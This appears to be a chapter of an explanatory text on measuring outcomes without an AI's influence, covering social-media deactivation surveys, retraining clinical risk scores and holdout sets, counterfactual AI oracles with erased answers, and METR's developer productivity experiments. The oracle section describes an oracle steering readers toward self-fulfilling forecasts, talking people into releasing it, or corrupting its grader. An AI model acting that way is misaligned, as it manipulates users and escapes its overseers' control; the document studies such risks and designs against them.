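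Other users' habits matter too. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. They first asked how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate their account while everyone else kept theirs, then how much if the other participating students at their university were also asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much a student would accept or pay to have all participating students' accounts deactivated, including their own. The researchers told students that some of the offers would be carried out, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. The table shows the averages for active users.

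| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| The student, when others are also asked to leave | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| All participating students, including this one | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) found that student TikTok users would, on average, have paid $24 for a campus without it. An experiment that paid the same users to quit one at a time would instead suggest that TikTok was worth $55 to the average user. The paper models the $79 difference as the cost of being off TikTok while everyone else is still on it. Paying people to quit individually therefore gives the wrong size and the wrong sign for TikTok's value to these students. When students who did not use TikTok were included, the average payment to remove it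 rose to $43.

These figures come from a selected group, since only 57% of the TikTok users who began the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused may value the app more. The researchers promised to deactivate accounts across a university only if they recruited two-thirds of its students, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%. Those who thought this more likely were willing to pay more, so the averages may understate how much students wanted everyone to leave. A general dislike of technology companies probably doesn't explain the results, because students who answered the same questions about map apps still wanted to be paid to give them up, even if everyone else did too.

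The students were valuing the whole app, including their friends' posts, so their answers don't show what they would have watched without the recommender. To find that out, a platform would have to remove the recommender for whole communities at once. TipTop shows people posts in the language they choose, so it could stop personalising the feed for everyone who uses one language. This would also change what creators in that language gain by tailoring posts to the algorithm. There would be few languages to compare. People would also keep the habits they had already formed, so the results would describe what happens after a recommender is switched off.

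## Patients kept out of a clinical risk score

Hospitals use risk scores to decide which patients need extra treatment. When a score works well, that treatment soon makes the hospital's records misleading for updating the score. For example, suppose 40 of 100 patients in the highest-risk group would have a heart attack without treatment. The score alerts their doctors, who treat them, and only 10 have one. A few years later, the hospital retrains the score on its latest records, in which 10% of similar patients had heart attacks. The new score puts such patients in a low-risk group, their doctors stop the treatment, and the heart attack rate rises to 40%.

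In the earlier cases, an analyst wanted the no-AI baseline to judge a system from outside. A clinical score is itself an estimate of that baseline. It is meant to predict for a doctor what will happen to a patient under ordinary care, so that the doctor can do more if the risk is high. If every high-risk patient gets a score and then treatment, the records contain only the 10% rate with treatment, not the 40% rate under ordinary care. One round of retraining on those records absorbs all of the score's influence into the estimated baseline, whereas in the football example the baseline absorbed part of the recommender's influence each year.

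The hospital could keep the old score, which was correct in this example, but a score that is never updated slowly becomes less accurate as patients age, treatments improve and diseases change.

### Retraining on treated patients

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, set out the problem formally. Let X be a patient's recorded features and let Y be 1 if the patient has the event and 0 otherwise. The first score, ρ₀, estimates E[Y | X] from a time when no score existed. Once doctors see ρ₀ for every patient, a score fitted to new records estimates something else:

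E[Y | X, do(ρ₀(X))]

Here do(ρ₀(X)) stands for computing the old score and giving it to the doctors. In one of the paper's examples, a drug raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors learn this from the score and take patients off the drug, and admissions fall. If the hospital then fits a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and later outcomes, the new score will underestimate the drug's danger.

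When a clinical score is retrained repeatedly, each score depends on the one before, ρₑ = h(ρₑ₋₁). A higher score leads to more treatment and fewer events, so h slopes downwards. A high score therefore produces a low event rate, which produces a low score next time, and the scores overshoot the stable point. The lender's scores instead raised the defaults they predicted, and retraining approached the stable point from one side.

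Liley and colleagues prove that h has exactly one stable point. If the slope of h there is −1 or steeper, retraining never settles unless it starts at that point, and the score tends towards alternating between two values. Retraining converges if treatment and risk respond gently enough to changes in the score.

In the heart-attack example, the scores can settle or keep alternating, depending on how doctors respond to them. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, treating everyone at 40%, half at 20% and nobody at zero, the event rate is 40% minus three-quarters of the score. Successive scores are 40%, 10%, 32.5%, 15.6% and 28.3%, and they settle near 22.9%. Doctors then treat 57% of the group, and 23 patients in 100 have heart attacks, compared with 10 under the original score. If doctors instead treat nobody scored at 10% or below, everyone at 25% or above, and a rising share in between,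 the slope between those thresholds is −2, and the scores alternate between 40% and 10% for as long as the hospital keeps retraining.

Like the lender's settled score, the 22.9% matches the records that result from using it. Liley and colleagues also construct a case in which the fitting method improves from one update to the next while the score's measured performance gets worse. A hospital in that position might reject the better method.

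Their theorem assumes that each score fits its data perfectly, that patients and doctors respond the same way every time, and that the hospital uses only its latest records. As with the lender, the hospital would learn more from older records, provided nothing else had changed between rounds.

### Leaving some patients unscored

*Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the hospital calculate no score for a randomly chosen group of patients. Their doctors can still use every treatment, but they decide by their own judgment. Everyone else gets a score. The hospital then fits the new score to the held-out patients only. It should hold them out near the end of the old score's use, so that their records are recent when the new score takes over.

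Patients who were scored but not treated cannot substitute for patients kept out of the score. Their doctors had seen the score and judged it safe not to treat them, often for reasons that nobody recorded.

In the heart-attack example, if the hospital holds out 100 of 1,000 high-risk patients and their doctors treat none of them, 40 have heart attacks instead of 10. The holdout costs 30 heart attacks. Retraining on treated patients and then withdrawing treatment would cost 300. But a holdout of five patients would give a wildly inaccurate score for the other 995. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

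ℓ(n) = k₁·n + k₂(n)·(N − n)

where N is the number of patients, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost for an unscored patient, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score came from n held-out records. As n grows, k₂ falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so the cheapest n lies somewhere between zero and N.

They also prove how the cost grows with the size of the population, counting only the events beyond those that would occur with perfectly accurate scores. They assume that risks drift gradually, that a score's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that the harm to each scored patient is proportional to that squared error. A simplified version of the argument ignores constants and considers a fixed period in which the hospital updates at intervals of length δ. It has three costs to add up:

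- The hospital holds out n patients at each of 1/δ updates, which costs n/δ.
- Scores fitted to n patients are imprecise, which costs N/n across the population.
- Risks drift between updates, which costs N·δ.

The product of these three costs is N² for any n and δ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at N^(2/3) each. The hospital achieves this with n = N^(1/3) and δ = N^(−1/3). With a million patients, that means 100 updates with 100 patients held out each time, and each cost is 10,000 units. If the population grows 1,000-fold, the total cost grows only 100-fold, so the cost per patient falls by 90%. Under the same assumptions, the cost of never updating, or of retraining on scored patients, grows at least in proportion to N.

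Few hospitals could retrain a score 100 times in a period. If the retraining schedule is fixed, the loss from drift does grow in proportion to N, and the best holdout size grows roughly as the square root of N. The holdout still does nearly as well as an imaginary scheme in which the hospital observes unscored patients without any loss. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that no method without a holdout can match this in general, because outcomes of scored patients do not identify what the risk would be without a score. Boeken and colleagues reached a similar result for decision systems.

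Their practical example is the ASPRE score, which uses measurements from early pregnancy, including ultrasound, to estimate the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Aspirin cuts that risk by about 37% but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors want to give it only to women who are likely to benefit. The researchers consider a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score that the health service refits every five years, so N is 400,000. They assume doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest predicted risk.

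The best holdout size is 12,684 pregnancies, with a 90% confidence interval from 10,811 to 14,556. A second method gives 13,313. The paper's abstract rounds the answer to about 10,000, and its text recommends about 12,000. A woman in the holdout has a 2.354% risk of pre-eclampsia, compared with 2.034% for a woman whose score is based on the holdout data. Over five years the plan leads to about 8,177 cases, some 1,240 fewer than if nobody had a score. The holdout accounts for about 41 additional cases.

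Those figures are illustrative. The researchers did not have the ASPRE data, so they used synthetic data made to resemble it to estimate how accuracy improves with n, and they took the treatment effects from published trials.

### Updating a score and measuring its effect

A trial of the score would also select people at random to go without it, but *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a trial from a holdout by its purpose. Researchers run a trial to learn whether the score helps, so they compare average outcomes with and without it. A hospital creates a holdout to get training data for updating the score, so it needs to learn how risk varies with age, blood pressure and every other feature in the score.

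The ethical justification differs too. Researchers can randomise patients in a trial because they are uncertain which arm will do better, a condition called equipoise. A hospital that withholds a score from some patients in order to update it already believes that the score helps, or it would have no reason to keep using it. A trial also ends once researchers have their answer, while the hospital needs a new holdout for every update.

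One random holdout can be used both to update the score and to measure its effect, as Chislett and colleagues point out, but the two uses may need different sizes. In the ASPRE example, the best size for updating is 12,684 women. The score lowers a woman's risk by 0.32 percentage points, and with a holdout of that size the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.14 points. The hospital would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no statistically significant effect.

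### Accurate scores that harm patients

Hospitals often adopt a score because it predicts well, then periodically check that it still does. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a score can pass this check while harming patients.

In their example, a medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most. They now die even sooner, which is consistent with the model's prediction.

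The usual measure of accuracy here is discrimination, a score's ability to give higher predictions to people who go on to have the outcome than to people who don't. Researchers summarise it with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. Random predictions have an AUC of 0.5 on average.

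In a made-up example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 of them survive six months whether or not they get radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. The table compares the score for these patients with the heart-attack score from the start of the section, adding to the heart-attack example 100 low-risk patients, 10 of whom have heart attacks.

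| | Radiotherapy score | Heart-attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or heart attacks among 200 patients, before the score | 100 | 50 |
| Deaths or heart attacks among 200 patients, with the score | 120 | 20 |
| AUC before | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| AUC after | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Using the radiotherapy score leads to 20 more deaths, yet its AUC rises. Using the heart-attack score prevents 30 heart attacks, but the score ends up predicting no better than guessing because treatment has lowered the high-risk group's rate to that of the low-risk group. A hospital that judged the scores by AUC would keep the radiotherapy score and withdraw the heart-attack score.

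Another common check is calibration. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients given a 30% risk have the event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a score calibrated both on the old records and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. The retrained score that settles at 22.9% does not contradict this, because it is calibrated to outcomes while it is in use, not to outcomes before any score was used.

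Their proofs assume that the score uses a single yes-or-no feature and that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Someone who knows the old policy can then tell whether the score did harm by checking whether the AUC rose or fell, because only one group's treatment has changed. They do not recommend this as a way to evaluate new scores, and real hospitals rarely have such uniform policies. They recommend a trial that gives the score to a random subset of caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. They note that guidance from the American and European drug regulators concentrates on monitoring predictive performance.

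### The ethics of withholding a score

Doctors normally owe each patient the best information available, and a hospital that doesn't score a patient withholds some of it. Chislett and colleagues accept that this conflicts with the duty to act in each patient's interest. A patient who doesn't know about the holdout would also reasonably expect the doctor to have the score.

The reply is that going without a holdout also harms patients. If the hospital retrains on scored patients or never updates the score, it gets worse for everyone, whereas a holdout limits the harm to a small group. This argument is strong for pre-eclampsia, where the holdout produces about one extra case for every 310 women in it. It is much weaker in the heart-attack example, where there would be three extra heart attacks for every ten patients held out. The more a score helps patients, the more misleading the records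 collected while it is in use, and the more harm a hospital does by withholding it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that where leaving even one patient unscored is unacceptable, the hospital must accept a worse score.

Chislett and colleagues would consider a holdout for Scotland's SPARRA score but regard one for the Epic Sepsis Model as unethical, even with consent. SPARRA estimates each patient's risk of an emergency admission within a year. Family doctors can look it up and may decide to follow some patients more closely, so a missing score does little immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model recalculates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and an alert may save a life.

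Asking for consent protects patients' right to choose but can bias the estimate. If the high-risk patients who volunteer are healthier than the rest, and 30% of them have heart attacks instead of 40%, the new score will underestimate the group's risk. Chislett and colleagues therefore see a case for randomising without consent where the possible harm is slight and slow to develop. They also consider withholding the score from whole hospitals or areas chosen at random. Patients in the same place would then receive the same care, though care would differ between places, and a few hospitals may not represent the rest. The researchers warn that holdouts without consent could damage trust in the health system, and they call for more research with patients and clinicians.

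### Doctors who have learned from the score

A doctor who has seen thousands of scores may start to recognise high-risk patients without one. If doctors treat half of the held-out heart-attack patients on their own initiative, 25 in 100 have heart attacks, not 40. The holdout then suggests that the score prevents 15 heart attacks per 100 patients, when it has prevented 30 compared with a hospital that never had it. (If doctors have come to rely on the score and lost some skill, the error goes the other way.)

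Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues do not think this matters much for updating the score. They argue that if the doctors' new habits last, they become part of ordinary care, and the new score should reflect ordinary care as it is now. That is reasonable for estimating what would happen if the score were switched off, but it leaves the score's effect since launch unknown.

It also depends on how doctors read the new score. A score of 25% describes a group in which half the patients are still treated. If doctors treat only patients above 30%, and so stop treating this group, its rate returns to 40%. The first score in any hospital carries the same danger, because doctors were already treating some patients before it existed. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledged in a 2023 preprint of their paper that the original ASPRE data may include women whose doctors had already given them aspirin. In the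 published version they describe an exaggerated case in which ordinary care leaves a group with a 60% risk and universal aspirin cuts it to 2%. A score retrained on the treated women then reassures doctors so much that the risk rises to 70%, higher than it was without a score.

The hospital can reduce the carry-over by assigning each doctor only scored patients or only held-out ones. That protects the holdout within one period, but a doctor who used the score in the previous period still remembers it.

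### Looking for a natural holdout

One alternative to deliberate withholding is a quasi-experiment, in which an analyst looks for patients who went without the score or the treatment for reasons unrelated to their health. If doctors treat everyone with a score above 20%, the analyst can compare patients at 19% with those at 21%, as with the lender's bands. But an updated score also has to cover patients at 40%, all of whom were treated. The doctors of patients at 19% also saw a score, which may have made them less watchful.

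A comparison of outcomes before and after the score's introduction also includes the effects of everything else that changed. Suppose fewer patients smoke now, so the untreated heart attack rate has fallen from 40% to 30%, and the rate with the score in use is 10%. The score prevents 20 heart attacks per 100 patients, but a comparison with the old records would give 30. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise this objection to before-and-after comparisons in general.

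A hospital could also record each treatment and model its effect. This works only if the records include every factor that affects both the decision to treat and the patient's risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that clinical records can show how far a score influenced a decision, even if they show the decision itself. Chislett and colleagues say that many British settings lack the systems needed to record interventions.

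Some of the same researchers had no holdout for Scotland's emergency-admissions score, so they gave each patient the higher of the existing score and a refitted one. In the heart-attack example, this would have kept the score at 40% and the treatment in place. They say the method does not generalise. One drawback is that the score would stay at 40% even if the untreated risk really fell to 20%.

Introducing a score in stages comes closer to a true holdout. Researchers in Wales studied a score for emergency admissions with a stepped-wedge trial, in which practices start using the score in random order and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Developers can also update the score with data from unscored patients at the waiting practices, but only until the last practice starts using it.

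## An AI oracle whose answers are sometimes withheld

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) build a holdout into the training of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle can act only through its answers, but people read them and change their plans. The design hides a small, random share of the answers from everyone and trains the oracle on those alone.

### Answers that make themselves true

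Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the problem with an oracle that forecasts company profits. Investors and customers react to its forecasts, so a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast and the oracle predicts 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

Suppose we reward the oracle for the accuracy of every forecast it publishes. A forecast of 6 misses by 1.8, and a higher one has a smaller error. Training therefore raises the forecast to 10.5, where the outcome is 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5 and the error is zero. This is a self-confirming prediction, which is correct because people read it. As with the lender's settled score, the forecasts in the latest records match the outcomes, and the records contain no sign that the company would have made 6 unaided.

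Sometimes more than one answer would prove correct once people acted on it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle answers 10%, investors stay away and 10% becomes correct. If it answers 90%, they invest and 90% becomes correct. An answer of 80% would also be correct, though only precariously. The question gives the oracle no grounds for choosing among these answers, yet its choice largely determines what happens to the startup. Rubi and Johannes, who wrote about oracles in the SERI MATS research programme, worry that an oracle scored on accuracy would favour whichever answer makes the world easiest to predict.

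People do adapt to predictions in this way. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants faced the same choice five times and saw after each round what an AI had predicted. The AI's prediction rule never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because participants changed their behaviour.

### Rewarding only the hidden answers

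Armstrong and O'Rourke call the hiding of an answer an erasure. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and pays the reward. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it said. The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is one example.

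Let ε be the probability of an erasure. Published answers earn nothing whatever their readers do, so the expected reward is ε times the expected score given an erasure. With squared error, that is

E[R] = −ε · [(o − E[F | E])² + Var(F | E)]

When an erasure occurs, nobody reads o, so neither E[F | E] nor the variance depends on it. The oracle can only shrink the first term, which it minimizes by setting o = E[F | E], the expected outcome when its answer goes unread. For the company, that is 6. With ε at 1%, a forecast of 10.5 would lower the expected reward by 0.01 × 4.5² ≈ 0.2, even though it would have come true if published. Writing an answer to manipulate readers doesn't help either, because the oracle is rewarded only in episodes where nobody reads its answer.

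Armstrong and O'Rourke model the danger as an arbitrarily clever oracle that would gain the maximum reward by talking people into releasing it. The argument holds even for such an oracle, provided that it cannot tamper with the automated checker and that its answer cannot leak during an erasure.

They trained a small neural network this way on 26 fictional companies, whose unaided profits ran from 0 to 25. Its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because it was predicting what each company would earn without a published forecast. Under the 70% and 60% rule, a perfectly trained oracle's published forecast is too low by 30% of the company's unaided profit, or 7.5 for the strongest company.

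### Training on episodes picked at random

Wei Dai (2019) argues in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the design is a familiar kind of machine learning. In supervised learning, a program compares a model's output with a correct label and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The output normally doesn't influence the label. When a question is about the future, the label is whatever happens next, so an answer that people read could influence it. Erasing the answer prevents this, and the episodes with erased answers are the ones used for training.

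The oracle also never stops training, so it can keep up as the world changes, unlike a model fitted once to data from before deployment. The random draw comes after the oracle has answered. Wei Dai quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that this matters because, if the oracle cannot predict the draw, the questions it trains on do not differ noticeably from the ones it answers in public. Good behaviour in training would then imply good behaviour in public. This guarantee covers the questions and answers but not the outcomes, which for the company are 6 after a hidden forecast and 7.8 after a published one.

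Wei Dai disputes Armstrong and O'Rourke's claim that the design is safe. One problem is that training might produce a system that pursues some other goal and scores well only along the way. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that the grader is a physical machine, which a capable oracle might try to corrupt. Christiano answered that the training algorithm doesn't reward learning to do so. Wei Dai came to think that training would have to produce a system that minimises its error while ignoring its influence on the correct answer, and called this a rather unnatural kind of agent.

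### The world an erasure shows

The erasures make a better holdout than most. Every question has the same known chance of going unanswered, so overlap holds everywhere. An erasure also withholds the answer from the whole audience, which TipTop's experiment did not do, so there is no spillover of that answer from readers to non-readers.

Withholding an answer doesn't remove the influence of earlier answers. Armstrong's *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) describes a version of the oracle that predicts the next observation from the full history followed by an erasure marker. That history includes all the oracle's earlier answers, most of which people have read. The baseline is therefore the world in which people don't read this answer but did read most of the earlier ones, which is a form of the stepwise inaction baseline.

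For example, suppose the oracle forecasts the company's profit every month, and half of any gain above 6 carries over to the next month. In the first month, the oracle correctly predicts an unaided profit of 6, and publication lifts it to 7.8. The second month's unaided profit is then 6.9, which publication lifts to about 9. If we ignore the rare erasures, the unaided profit settles near 8.6 and the actual profit near 11.1. A hidden forecast at that point would correctly show that publishing that month's forecast adds about 2.6. But the company would be making 6 if the oracle had never existed, so the oracle's full effect is about twice as much, 5.1.

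Withholding an answer may also change how people behave. Investors who are used to a monthly forecast could take a missing one as bad news, and the oracle would then learn how a nervous market behaves rather than how the market would behave without an oracle.

Rubi and Johannes consider training an oracle to predict a world without oracles and conclude that nobody knows how to do it. People in such a world would want to build an oracle, so the designer would have to suppose that oracles are impossible, and the predictions would then be about a world very unlike ours. A random draw also can't place a question in that world so that we can observe the outcome. Longer erasures don't solve this because, as with the reminder assistant, independent draws almost never produce a long run of silence.

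### Ten oracles and one random draw

When each oracle's answers are withheld at random and independently, several oracles also rarely have their answers withheld at the same time. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each build a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices as though nobody will read its own answer, but people will still read the other oracle's answer.

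Suppose that two oracles forecast the company's profit and that investors follow the average of the forecasts they can see. When the first oracle's forecast is hidden, investors nearly always see the second's. If the second oracle forecasts 6, the profit is 7.8, so the first learns to forecast 7.8. The second then trains on episodes in which investors have seen 7.8, and learns to forecast 8.9. Both forecasts rise towards 10.5, the self-confirming prediction that erasures were supposed to prevent. Sometimes both forecasts are hidden and the profit is 6, but with ε at 1% this happens in only one in 100 of each oracle's training episodes, which lowers the final forecast from 10.5 to about 10.4.

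If the answers of ten oracles are withheld independently, all ten are withheld together with probability 0.01¹⁰, or once in 10²⁰ episodes. People asking a million questions a second would wait about three million years, on average, for a question that no oracle answered. If a single random draw governs all ten, their answers are withheld together 1% of the time. About 100 of every ten thousand questions would then get no oracle's answer, and each oracle would learn to answer 6.

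Coordination has to be nearly complete, though. If nine oracles share a draw and the tenth uses its own, investors see the tenth's forecast in 99% of the episodes on which the nine train. Under the same assumption about investors, all ten end up near 10.4 again. The damage would be smaller if investors gave less weight to a lone forecast than to ten that agree.

A shared draw would require competing companies to agree on which questions count as the same and to keep the result secret until every oracle has answered. It would also cover only the systems that take part. Rubi and Johannes point out that many existing systems make predictions, that some of these predictions have been self-fulfilling, and that people can make self-fulfilling predictions without any machine, as in an asset bubble. The erasures would show a world without the ten oracles' current answers but with everyone else's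 forecasts, which is still a useful baseline for judging the ten.

### Few erasures, and questions asked twice

With ε at 1%, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training episodes. Rubi and Johannes call such training expensive and slow, and note that it makes no use of the published episodes. Raising ε to 10% would give ten times as much data without changing the best answer, because ε only multiplies the expected reward. But the oracle would then withhold one answer in ten from users.

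Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking many questions, hiding all the answers in one erasure, and adding up the scores. Five hundred forecasts hidden on the same day yield 500 outcomes, but a market crash that day would affect them all. Each outcome must also be observable without the answer. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, they must try it even when the answer is hidden, or the oracle learns nothing from the episode.

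One response is to erase answers only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning, as the oracle design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) does. Users then get every answer, but the baseline is only as good as the model, a weakness it shares with Carroll and colleagues' recommender baseline.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, remove the incentive to steer readers in a different way. They train their system on a fixed dataset and never adjust it based on the effects of its published answers. If several answers would be self-fulfilling, separate code chooses among them using written rules that people can audit. Later outcomes may be added to the dataset for a future training run, but they come from a world where people have read the system's answers. Erasures also remove the incentive, and they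 provide data on what happens without the answer, which a fixed dataset does not. The paper leaves the case of several interacting predictors to future work.

The holdout also fails if people get the answer some other way. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased. The first would learn to predict what happens when people read the second's answer, and both oracles' answers would climb towards 10.5, as with the competing oracles. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to ask again anyway, perhaps by rephrasing the question, because they will want to know the answer. Even the answer to a related question can reveal the hidden one.

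It does little harm if operators occasionally ask again after an erasure and publish the second answer. The company forecast settles at about 6.2 instead of 6 if they do this after one erasure in ten, and at about 7.3 if they do it after half of the erasures. They could drop those episodes from training, but people are most likely to ask again about the most important questions, so the oracle would have little data on them.

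### Whether the unread answer is the useful one

Heitzig objects that the oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, so the prediction doesn't apply to anyone who reads it. For example, an investor who reads a forecast of 6 will see a profit of 7.8. But this forecast is the right one for measuring influence, and Armstrong suggests comparing it with what the oracle would predict without assuming an erasure. For the company, the two forecasts are 6 and 10.5, and the gap indicates how far a forecast could move the outcome.

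The counterfactual answer is also the right one for warnings, which people hope will prove false. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a stylised epidemic in which the authorities act if the forecast probability of an outbreak is above one half, and acting always prevents it. No published probability can be correct, because a high one prevents the outbreak and a low one lets it happen. The counterfactual oracle would forecast 100%, and the authorities would act. The paper proposes publishing two forecasts, one for if the authorities act and one for if they don't. Both can be correct, but an oracle trained only on erasures would see few cases in which the authorities had acted.

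For questions where people want to know what will happen once they have the answer, Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range. Under certain conditions, the range runs from the outcome with no answer to the self-confirming prediction that repeated forecasting would reach from there. One condition is that a range never provokes a stronger reaction than the single values inside it. For the company, the range is 6 to 10.5. The 6 could be estimated from erasures, but the 10.5 depends on how people would react to forecasts that the oracle has never published, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate that.

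## Programmers and endoscopists asked to work without AI again

The designers of an oracle can hide an answer before anyone reads it, but when people already use an AI every day, an experimenter who wants to study their unaided work has to ask them to give it up. Some refuse, which tends to make the AI look less useful than it is. Others agree but may have lost some of the skill they had before the AI arrived, and any such loss makes the AI look more useful than it is. The unaided work that the experimenter observes is therefore a poor guide to how people would work if the AI had never been deployed.

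### Two experiments with programmers

METR, an independent organisation that studies risks from AI, has run two experiments on how much AI speeds up experienced open-source developers (METR, 2026). In the first, between February and June 2025, 16 developers submitted 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

One participant, Domenic, maintains jsdom, a program of over a million lines that imitates a web browser. He listed 19 pieces of work in advance, each of which he expected to take two hours or less, and estimated how long each would take. He could use AI on nine of them. METR paid him $150 an hour, and he recorded his screen as he worked. To compare the two conditions, METR fitted a model of roughly this form:

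log(time) = a + b·log(estimate) + c·AI + noise

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and e^c is the time a task takes with AI divided by the time it takes without. The estimate accounts for differences in task size. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had thought AI was helping. On average they overestimated its effect by 40 percentage points, according to a later survey report by METR (2026).

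*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, estimates how much the result might vary if other researchers repeated the experiment. If AI's effect varies between groups of programmers as much as effects vary between medical and economic trials, the effect in 95% of repeats would be between 55% less time per task and 193% more. The reanalysis still puts the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%.

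The uncertainty is large, but the no-AI condition was fairly free of AI's influence. Domenic had hardly used coding agents before the study, so his unaided work was probably much like his work in earlier years. METR also saw no sign that having AI had changed which tasks developers did.

### Tasks that developers kept back

METR began the second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. By then many developers used agents such as Claude Code, which write and run code with little supervision.

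| Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR is more concerned about the developers and tasks missing from the data. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the results an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers declined to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

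That figure is a share of developers, and METR doesn't report what share of tasks they held back. Suppose it was 30%, and that AI saves 60% of the time on those tasks and 5% on the rest. The true average saving is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5% = 21.5%, but the study would find 5%. Adding more developers of the same kind wouldn't fix this error. METR randomises a task only after someone submits it, so the comparison is fair for the submitted tasks but doesn't measure the saving on the others.

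The missing tasks may also be longer than the others. One developer said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. If the held-back tasks take 20 hours without AI and the others take two, AI in the same example saves about half of the developer's total working hours.

As with the reminder assistant, we can work out how much the missing cases could change the answer. AI can't save more than all of the time on a task, so the average saving is at most 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 100% = 33.5%. There is no similar lower limit, because AI could make a task take many times longer. If AI helps with the held-back tasks at least as much as with the others, the saving is between 5% and 33.5%. The reason to believe this is that the developers expected AI to help with those tasks, but the developers in the first study were badly wrong about how much AI helped them.

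Some developers also dropped tasks after METR had assigned them to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. This undermines the randomisation. If the dropped tasks were the slowest, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is, which again hides some of AI's benefit.

METR gives two other explanations. The first is that it had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Pay and attachment to AI changed at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects, although METR attributes most of the refusals to higher expectations of AI. The second is that developers had trouble recording their hours when several agents ran at once. A developer who did another task while an agent worked for an hour might count that hour twice, which would make work with AI look slower. The design suited people who did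 one task at a time, as Domenic did.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers, and that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

### Other ways to get a baseline

Some of METR's proposed remedies keep the no-AI condition and try to get people to accept it. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might do this, but the cost rises as AI improves. At $150 an hour, the 20-hour issue would cost METR $3,000 without AI and $300 with it. METR could also randomly assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody could then hold back particular tasks, but more people would refuse to join, and the experiment would be worse at detecting an effect. Another option is to give everyone the same fixed task.

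The other group of studies has no condition in which people work without AI. These studies rely on records of how developers use AI, questionnaires, and tests of what agents can do alone. METR has also examined whether 5,305 transcripts of its staff's Claude Code sessions could put an upper limit on the gain from AI.

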